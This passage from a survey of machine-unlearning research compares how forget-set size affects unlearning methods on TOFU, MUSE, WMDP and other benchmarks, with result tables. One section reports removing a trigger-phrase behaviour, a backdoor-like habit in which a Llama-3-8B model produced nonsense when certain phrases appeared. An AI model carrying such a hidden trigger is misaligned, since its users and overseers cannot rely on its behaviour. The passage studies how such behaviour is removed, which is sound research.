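The "full" set is also small, with only the first 600 of about 25,000 documents (2.4%), following the original RMU experiments. The 5% set is therefore 30 documents and the 1% set is 6. The experiment doesn't show whether all 25,000 would work better than 600, and the test could show little further improvement, since RMU's 72.0 is already close to the 75 that a model would score by guessing.

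Pal and colleagues also checked whether models unlearned on a small forget set resembled those unlearned on the full set in other ways. When they blended the weights of one model of each kind, unlearning effectiveness stayed about the same at every mixture. Adversarial prompts lowered effectiveness by 21 points for the 5% model and 22 for the full one. However, forgetting from a smaller set can be less durable when someone later finetunes the model.

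### The same test on MUSE

Pal and colleagues repeated the experiment on MUSE, where the forget set is all the text the model must forget rather than a sample from a field. A 5% subset therefore leaves out 95% of that text. MUSE's own test of forget-set size instead increases the amount of text to forget.

The table compares the full forget set with random 5% subsets. Word-for-word and factual recall should be close to the retrained model's, and the retained-knowledge score should be high. The last column gives the amount of training, in passes over a full forget set.

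| Text | Model | Word-for-word recall | Factual recall | Retained knowledge | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | Untouched | 99.6 | 58.3 | 67.0 | – |
| Books | Retrained | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 | – |
| Books | RMU, full | 5.4 | 18.7 | 40.3 | 1 |
| Books | RMU, 5% | 4.0 | 19.4 | 54.6 | 1 |
| Books | NPO, full | 0.0 | 0.0 | 31.3 | 1 |
| Books | NPO, 5% | 0.0 | 3.5 | 36.2 | 0.4 |
| News | Untouched | 58.3 | 62.9 | 54.3 | – |
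| News | Retrained | 20.8 | 33.3 | 53.8 | – |
| News | RMU, full | 21.0 | 54.7 | 44.8 | 10 |
| News | RMU, 5% | 20.2 | 13.0 | 40.9 | 10 |
| News | NPO, full | 0.0 | 48.0 | 37.9 | 10 |
| News | NPO, 5% | 7.4 | 34.3 | 32.8 | 0.6 |

On the books, the small sets removed about as much as the full set, and the RMU model kept more of its other knowledge. On the news, RMU's factual recall of 13.0 has a standard deviation of 17.2 over the five draws. Some draws must have removed nearly all of the facts and others far fewer, so the choice of documents mattered a lot.

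The NPO runs on MUSE don't isolate the effect of forget-set size, because the runs with smaller sets also got less training. On the news data, the 5% runs got about a seventeenth as much training as the full run. With 10% of the articles and half a pass of training, word-for-word recall was 20.5, almost exactly the retrained model's level. But MUSE's privacy score, which should be near 0, was −99.6, no better than the −98.7 before unlearning.

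### Why so few documents can be enough

Pal and colleagues suggest that unlearning depends mainly on a few important words. They had OpenAI's o1 model pick out the terms about biology, chemistry and disease in the small WMDP sets, then ran RMU on those words alone. This produced most, but not all, of the unlearning effect. Important terms recur across documents, so a random 5% of the documents contains about 14% of the full set's keywords.

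They also suspect, but didn't test, that the documents are too similar to count as separate pieces of evidence and that the effect would shrink if the examples were independent. Another weakness is that the keyword experiment ran for 300 epochs, while the ordinary 5% set needed 20. The keyword texts are much shorter, so it is hard to say which run involved more training.

The test may also make the task too easy. In sample outputs, the unlearned models continued biology texts with gibberish. Learning to produce gibberish in response to biological vocabulary is a simpler change than losing the answers to 1,273 separate questions, but either one reduces multiple-choice accuracy to chance. Pal and colleagues take the effect as a sign that current benchmarks or their scoring may be too simple.

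The simple model of gradient ascent, in which all inputs have 1% of their squared length in common, also shows when a small forget set should work. In that model, training on 400 forget examples shifts each forgotten answer by 4.99 units. Training on only 20 of them, each repeated 20 times as often, still shifts the answers to the other 380 by 4.00 units, because the total update to the shared part is the same.

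Any retained answer with the same shared part also shifts by 4.00, so a small forget set is useful only if the shared part belongs to the forgotten material and not to the retained material. This is roughly true of WMDP, where biological vocabulary distinguishes the field. *The WMDP Benchmark* used Wikipedia text as its retain set after finding that its method worked better when the retained text was clearly different from the forgotten text.

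TOFU uses the same template for the authors to forget and the authors to keep, so question-answer pairs about one author don't show the model which 19 others to forget. A coreset effect should therefore not occur across authors, but one might occur among the pairs about a single author, because the author's name links them. An experimenter could test this by supplying 1, 5 or 20 pairs about each of 20 authors, training for the same 63 steps each time, and measuring forgetting on all 400 pairs.

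### A case where more examples helped

Zhao, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *RapidUn*, also varied the number of examples for a fixed target, and more data improved every method they tested. The target was a behaviour of a Llama-3-8B model, which answered with science-fiction nonsense whenever a question contained certain trigger phrases. Each run used 10 to 80 examples of this behaviour and 120 examples of normal behaviour to retain, and they repeated each run with three seeds.

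The table shows the share of questions with known triggers that still produced nonsense, which was 0.84 before unlearning. The gradient-ascent baseline includes a retain loss. LoReUn weights each example based on its loss, and RapidUn weights examples based on their estimated effects on one another.

| Forget examples | Gradient ascent | LoReUn | RapidUn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
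| 20 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 40 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 80 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

More data also helped with trigger variants the model had not seen. With RapidUn, the share of nonsense answers to these variants fell from 0.15 to 0.08.

Part of the improvement may come from longer training. Zhao and colleagues trained for two epochs on the combined data, one example at a time, and drew three retained examples for each forget example. If each epoch draws as many examples as the combined data contains, the run grew from 260 steps to 400, and the steps on forget examples rose from about 65 to 100. Both increased by about half, while the forget set grew eightfold.

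Variety probably matters more here than on WMDP, because the triggers fall into three families, each with several variants, and 10 examples can't cover them well. The scores also had more room to improve, since a retrained model still produced nonsense for about 5% of the questions. Zhao and colleagues didn't test a representation method, so the experiment doesn't show whether RMU would have gained as much from the extra examples.

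The additional examples did hardly any harm. Perplexity on normal questions, a measure of prediction error where lower is better, went from 45.3 to 45.5 with gradient ascent and from 45.0 to 44.7 with RapidUn. The larger forget set did not damage the model because it added examples of the same habit, whereas each larger TOFU task adds new authors to forget.

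## Larger corpora and other size comparisons

MUSE's scalability test adds new material at each size, as TOFU does, but it uses real news articles and much larger forget sets, from 0.8 to 3.3 million tokens. MUSE reports that models keep less of their other knowledge as the forget set grows. The cause is unclear because larger sets again bring more update steps. Plain gradient ascent and plain NPO can't show this decline because both already score zero at the smallest size.

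Other researchers have varied the number of separate facts or people. Their experiments raise two further difficulties, because some facts follow from others that the model retains, and some were never properly learned.

### The news test

The text consists of BBC articles collected after August 2023. Llama-2-7B came out before then, so it can't have seen them, and Lee and colleagues finetuned it on them for five epochs. They divided the articles at random into a forget set, a retain set and a holdout set that the model never trains on. The standard forget set has 0.8 million tokens. For the size test, they collected more articles from the same source, enlarged the forget set to 3.3 million tokens and measured the models at four sizes. (One table in their paper lists 3.3 million tokens for the Harry Potter books, but the others give 1.1 million for the books and 3.3 million for the extended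 news set.)

The random division makes this a hard case for gradient ascent, because forgotten and retained articles have the same style and often the same subjects. A real request would more likely cover one publisher or one person.

Lee and colleagues tested six methods at each size: gradient ascent and NPO, each used alone, with a retain loss, or with a KL term on the retain set. Each batch holds 32 passages of 2,048 tokens, so one epoch takes about 12 steps at the smallest size and 50 at the largest. If the sizes are evenly spaced, the two middle sizes take about 25 and 38 steps.

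MUSE keeps the retained articles used in training separate from those used in evaluation, with 1.6 million tokens in each group. A method therefore can't raise its score by training on the evaluation articles, as it could in TOFU's 90% task. But the training group stays the same size as the forget set grows, so it is twice as large as the smallest forget set and half as large as the largest. If training pairs each forget passage with one retained passage, as TOFU does, an epoch covers half of the retained training text at the smallest size and all of it twice at the largest.

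### MUSE's scores

Three of MUSE's scores use ROUGE-L, the word-overlap measure that TOFU also uses, on a scale from 0 to 100:

- Word-for-word recall (VerbMem) measures how closely the model continues a passage from the forget set when it sees only the opening.
- Factual recall (KnowMem) measures how well the model answers questions about the forget set.
- Retained knowledge is the same question-answering score on the retain set, and serves as MUSE's measure of utility.

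GPT-4 wrote the questions from randomly chosen excerpts. Each answer had to be a short phrase that appears word for word in the excerpt. For example, the answer to a question about what position the MP Stuart McDonald has taken up is "The SNP's new treasurer".

The privacy score measures whether an outsider could tell that the model once trained on the forget set. The test compares the probabilities that the model gives to the least likely tokens in forgotten articles and in unseen ones. The result is an AUC, which is 0.5 if the two groups look alike and 0 or 1 if the test separates them perfectly. The privacy score is then

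$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{unlearned} - \text{AUC}_{retrained}}{\text{AUC}_{retrained}}$$

expressed as a percentage. On the news, the retrained model's AUC is 0.47, so the score can range from −100 (the forgotten articles still look familiar) to about 113 (they look suspiciously unfamiliar). Zero is ideal.

### Results at 0.8 million tokens

The table lists the scores at the smallest size and the epoch from which Lee and colleagues took each model. It also includes task vectors, a method that trains the model further on the forget set and then subtracts the resulting weight change from the original model.

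| Model | Epoch | Word-for-word recall | Factual recall | Privacy score | Retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | – | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Retrained | – | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent, retain loss | 7 | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1 | 27.3 |
| Gradient ascent, KL term | 10 | 27.4 | 50.2 | −96.1 | 44.8 |
| NPO | 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.4 | 0.0 |
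| NPO, retain loss | 10 | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8 | 40.5 |
| NPO, KL term | 10 | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8 | 45.4 |
| Task vectors | – | 57.2 | 66.2 | −99.8 | 55.8 |

Of the six combinations, the two with the KL term preserved the most knowledge, but those models could still answer many questions about the forgotten articles, and their privacy scores had barely changed. Plain gradient ascent had the best privacy score of any unlearning method, presumably because the ruined model assigned similarly low probabilities to forgotten and unseen articles.

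Plain NPO collapsed even though its loss is bounded. AdamW and the way the program computes NPO's weight W may each have contributed. MUSE's formula uses the probability of a whole passage. With β = 0.1 and 2,048 tokens, W would drop to 0.23 once each token had become 1% less likely, long before the model lost its abilities.

If the program instead averages the log-probability over the tokens, W would still be 0.52 after the model went from near-certainty to guessing uniformly among Llama 2's 32,000 tokens. NPO would then be only a little gentler than gradient ascent. This would explain the collapse, but it is a conjecture that needs checking against the released code.

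### What the size curves can show

If the scores at the smallest size match those in the table, the curves for plain gradient ascent and plain NPO start at zero and cannot fall, so any decline must come from the four versions with a retain loss or KL term.

The curves also don't measure forgetting, so a method can do well on them while removing very little. At 0.8 million tokens, task vectors kept all of the model's retained knowledge and removed almost nothing. If they did the same at every size, their curve would be flat and higher than all the others. Lee and colleagues left task vectors out of the size test, but the methods with a KL term also forgot too little, so their curves may be misleading in the same way. A falling curve could even mean that a method had begun to forget properly.

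The scores are also fairly imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for NPO with a retain loss runs from 34.7 to 46.2, and the intervals for both KL methods overlap it. Lee and colleagues computed these intervals by resampling a single model's answers, so they reflect only the choice of questions and exclude the further variation from different training seeds. Asking the same questions at every size would make the comparison more precise than the intervals imply, but a drop of two or three points between neighbouring sizes would still be weak evidence.

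The largest uncertainty is the amount of training. In three of the four versions with a retain loss or KL term, Lee and colleagues used the model from the tenth epoch, when its retained knowledge was 10 to 15 points below the retrained model's. Their rule stops a run at the first epoch below that level, so all three runs would have had to stay above it for nine epochs and then drop suddenly in the tenth. It seems more likely that they all ran for ten epochs regardless. If the runs in the size test also lasted ten epochs, they took about 122 steps at the smallest size and 504 at the largest.

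A simple control would compare four epochs on the smallest set with one epoch on the largest, about 50 steps each. The slowest of the six methods takes 9.1 seconds per step on Lee and colleagues' eight graphics processors, so each run would take less than eight minutes. If the two models kept about the same amount of knowledge, the number of steps would explain most of the reported decline.

### How little of the text the questions cover

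Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*, object that MUSE has models unlearn a large collection of sentences but tests only a very small part of it. They propose a method that trains a model on its own answers to sensitive questions until the original answers disappear. To try it on MUSE, they kept only the news sentences that overlap with the answers to the test questions, which left 454 sentences to forget and 1,714 to retain. Assuming roughly 25 tokens per sentence, the forget sentences total about 11,000 tokens, or 1.4% of the standard forget set.

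Their method did better than SimNPO on this reduced set, but they draw no conclusion from this result because they consider MUSE's evaluation insufficient.

MUSE's questions cover only a small part of the forget set, but they come from randomly chosen excerpts, so they can estimate how much the model has forgotten on average if the unlearning method treats all the articles alike. They can't show that the model has forgotten every article, which is what a person who asks for erasure cares about. They also can't distinguish a method that unlearned all 0.8 million tokens from one that trained on only the few sentences in the test.

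The objection is weaker against the published size curves, because they use questions about retained articles. It would matter more for curves that measured forgetting. Questions about the first 0.8 million tokens would cover only a quarter of the material at the largest size, so each size would also need questions about the newly added articles.

### A rerun that also tracked forgetting

Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, reran the scaling test with a method that doesn't change the model's weights. They are interested in finance, where testing a language model's stock picks on past data gives misleading results if the model was trained on text about what happened next.

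The method, divergence decoding, uses two small helper models. One (p) trains on the text to forget and the other (q) on text to retain. When the large model P generates a token, the program adjusts its logits:

$$\hat{l} = l_P + \alpha\,(l_q - l_p)$$

The large model becomes less likely to produce tokens to which helper model p assigns a higher probability than helper model q does. Where the two helpers agree, the large model's output stays the same. The method resembles ULD, which subtracts the logits of a single assistant model. On MUSE, Merchant and Levy used helpers with 1.3 billion parameters and very simple ones that predict each token from the two before it.

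Merchant and Levy measured retained knowledge at each size, as Lee and colleagues had, and added questions about the original forget set. The added questions check for a failure specific to methods with a helper model. As the helper trains on more text, it may forget the earliest articles, and the large model would then start to reveal them again. They report strong performance on the scaling test.

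That result doesn't show that gradient ascent or NPO would scale better, since the large model's weights never change. Merchant and Levy also chose α for their main MUSE results by comparing the output with the retrained model, which a developer would not have. The helpers add about 37% to the computation for each token a 7-billion-parameter model generates.

A larger forget set makes divergence decoding compare better with gradient ascent on compute, because gradient ascent has to train the large model on more text. By Merchant and Levy's formula, if every model trains for ten epochs, divergence decoding takes less compute than gradient ascent until the model has processed about 29 million tokens during use with MUSE's smallest forget set, or about 190 million with its largest.

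### Facts that support one another

MUSE and TOFU test forgotten facts with direct questions. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu et al., 2025) also tests whether someone could infer a forgotten fact from other information the model retains. For example, a model that no longer states that Mount Fuji is a volcano may still retain the facts that the mountain has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters.

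Their standard forget set has 200 facts from a public database, and the model had high confidence in all of them. After unlearning, they search for related facts that the model still retains, up to three links away. Another language model then rates from 0 to 5 how strongly those facts support the forgotten one. Unlearning effectiveness is the average fall in this rating, relative to the rating before unlearning. In most of their tests, effectiveness measured this way was at least 20% lower than when they considered only the forgotten fact.

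The forget sets tested on Llama-3-8B started at 50 facts. Between 50 and 100 facts, utility stayed fairly stable and the gap between the two measures of effectiveness remained large. With more facts, utility fell further and the gap narrowed. It narrowed because the model also lost surrounding facts, including true ones that nobody had asked it to forget, so the change is not a sign of better unlearning. A score that rises when the model loses supporting facts can therefore improve with forget-set size just because the damage spreads.

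Wei and colleagues fixed training at ten epochs for methods that use only the forget set and five for those that also train on retained facts, so larger sets again got more steps. From each run, they took the last epoch at which at least about 80% of the model's answers about neighbouring facts were unchanged, or the best epoch if none qualified. This rule partly explains the stable utility from 50 to 100 facts, because it selects an epoch scoring about 0.8 or higher whenever one exists. In the main experiment, with 200 facts and the same training set-up, all five methods scored between 0.88 and 1.00 on this measure, so any decline up to that size must have been modest.

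### From 10 to 1,000 facts

*ZeroUnlearn* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats unlearning as knowledge editing, which changes selected weights to alter particular facts. A feedforward layer multiplies an input vector by a weight matrix to get an output. ZeroUnlearn multiplies that weight matrix by a second matrix that maps the forgotten facts to a neutral output, such as the end-of-text signal. It also removes from the layer's output every direction that the old outputs for those facts used.

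This design limits the size of the forget set because removing n facts blocks up to n of the layer's output directions. Llama-3.2-3B has 3,072 such directions, so 50 facts block at most 1.6% of them, but 1,000 facts could block a third. The layer loses these directions for every text the model reads, not just for questions about the forgotten facts. This is calculated from the formula, not measured, but Lin and colleagues also describe the method as suitable only when the number of facts is small compared with the number of directions.

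The ZeroUnlearn paper tests ZeroUnlearn on 50 facts and a different version, ZeroUnlearn-GD, on 1,000. ZeroUnlearn-GD uses gradient descent and restricts the change so that the edited layer's output stays the same on a large sample of general knowledge. Comparing the results at 50 and 1,000 facts would therefore mix the effect of forget-set size with the effect of changing the method.

The table gives results for 1,000 facts on Llama-3.2-3B. The first two scores should fall and the third should stay high. MEMIT and AlphaEdit are older editing methods.

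| Model | Facts to forget | Same facts, reworded | Neighbouring facts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 22.1 | 19.6 | 20.6 | 12.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | over 1,000 |
| MEMIT | 13.8 | 14.5 | 17.8 | 12.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 1.4 | 10.2 | 15.7 | 12.8 |
| ZeroUnlearn-GD | 0.0 | 5.1 | 12.4 | 13.1 |

Gradient ascent destroyed the model. ZeroUnlearn-GD removed the facts and barely changed perplexity, but the model's score on neighbouring facts fell by about 40%. General language ability is again a poor guide to damage to related facts. The method was much less effective on a second set of 1,000 facts, where the score on the facts to forget fell only from 33.8 to 25.3.

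Lin and colleagues measured running time and memory for the small-set version on 10 to 1,000 facts. Running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of facts, from about 0.04 hours to between 3.4 and 3.8 hours, while total memory stayed between about 15 and 17 gigabytes. Extracting the vectors for each fact and editing the layers took most of the time. This editing method therefore follows TOFU's rule that work should grow in proportion to the forget set, but at 12 to 14 seconds per fact it is not especially fast.

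### Invented people in pictures

A forget set can also contain facts the model never learned. *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in two benchmarks for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. After finetuning on invented people, the models could rarely reproduce the names, jobs and other details they were later supposed to forget. Adding people to such a forget set increases its nominal size but adds little knowledge to remove.

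The ReMem benchmark has 20 invented people, with 100 images and 100 question-answer pairs for each. It uses this many pairs because more repetition improved memorization, although tests on one person showed signs of overfitting at around 180 pairs. After finetuning on ReMem, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave the correct detail 92% of the time and the 13-billion-parameter version 96%.

The main experiment removes 4 of the 20 people, or 20%. The table shows how often the models still gave the correct detail when the question named the person.

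| Method | Forgotten people, 7B | Retained people, 7B | Forgotten people, 13B | Retained people, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 27 | 57 | 40 | 68 |
| Gradient difference | 29 | 75 | 41 | 78 |
| NPO | 22 | 50 | 36 | 63 |

Both models forgot the most with NPO and also retained the least of what they were meant to keep, so its bounded loss did not make it less damaging than the other methods here. The larger model forgot less with the same number of epochs and learning rate. Comparing forget-set sizes across different models would therefore mix the effect of set size with the effect of the model.

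Kwon and colleagues also vary the share of people to forget on the 7-billion-parameter model. The smallest possible share is 5%, which is one person. With five epochs and batches of 64, one person gets about 8 update steps and four people get about 31, so the comparison, like TOFU's, confounds forget-set size with the number of update steps. One person is also a very small sample. If that person's details happened to be easy to forget, the 5% task would look easy.

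### The comparisons side by side

The next table sets these comparisons beside the main ones on TOFU, WMDP and RapidUn's trigger phrases.

| Comparison | Unit of size | Range | Held fixed | Trend as size grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU (Maini and colleagues) | Invented authors | 2 to 20 | Epochs, learning rate | Much more damage |
| TOFU, larger tasks (Zhang and colleagues) | Share of authors | 20% to 90% | Test questions for forgetting | NPO needs a higher retain weight |
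| MUSE news (Lee and colleagues) | Tokens | 0.8 to 3.3 million | Learning rate, batch size | Less retained knowledge |
| WMDP (Pal and colleagues) | Documents about one field | 6 to 600 | Target, approximate amount of training | Little change above about 30 documents |
| Trigger phrases (Zhao and colleagues) | Examples of one behaviour | 10 to 80 | Target, epochs | Better forgetting, hardly any extra damage |
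| Linked facts (Wei and colleagues) | Facts | 50 upwards | Epochs for each method, rule for choosing the epoch | Stable utility up to 100, then a larger decline |
| ZeroUnlearn costs (Lin and colleagues) | Facts | 10 to 1,000 | Model, editing method | Time grows about linearly, memory only slightly |
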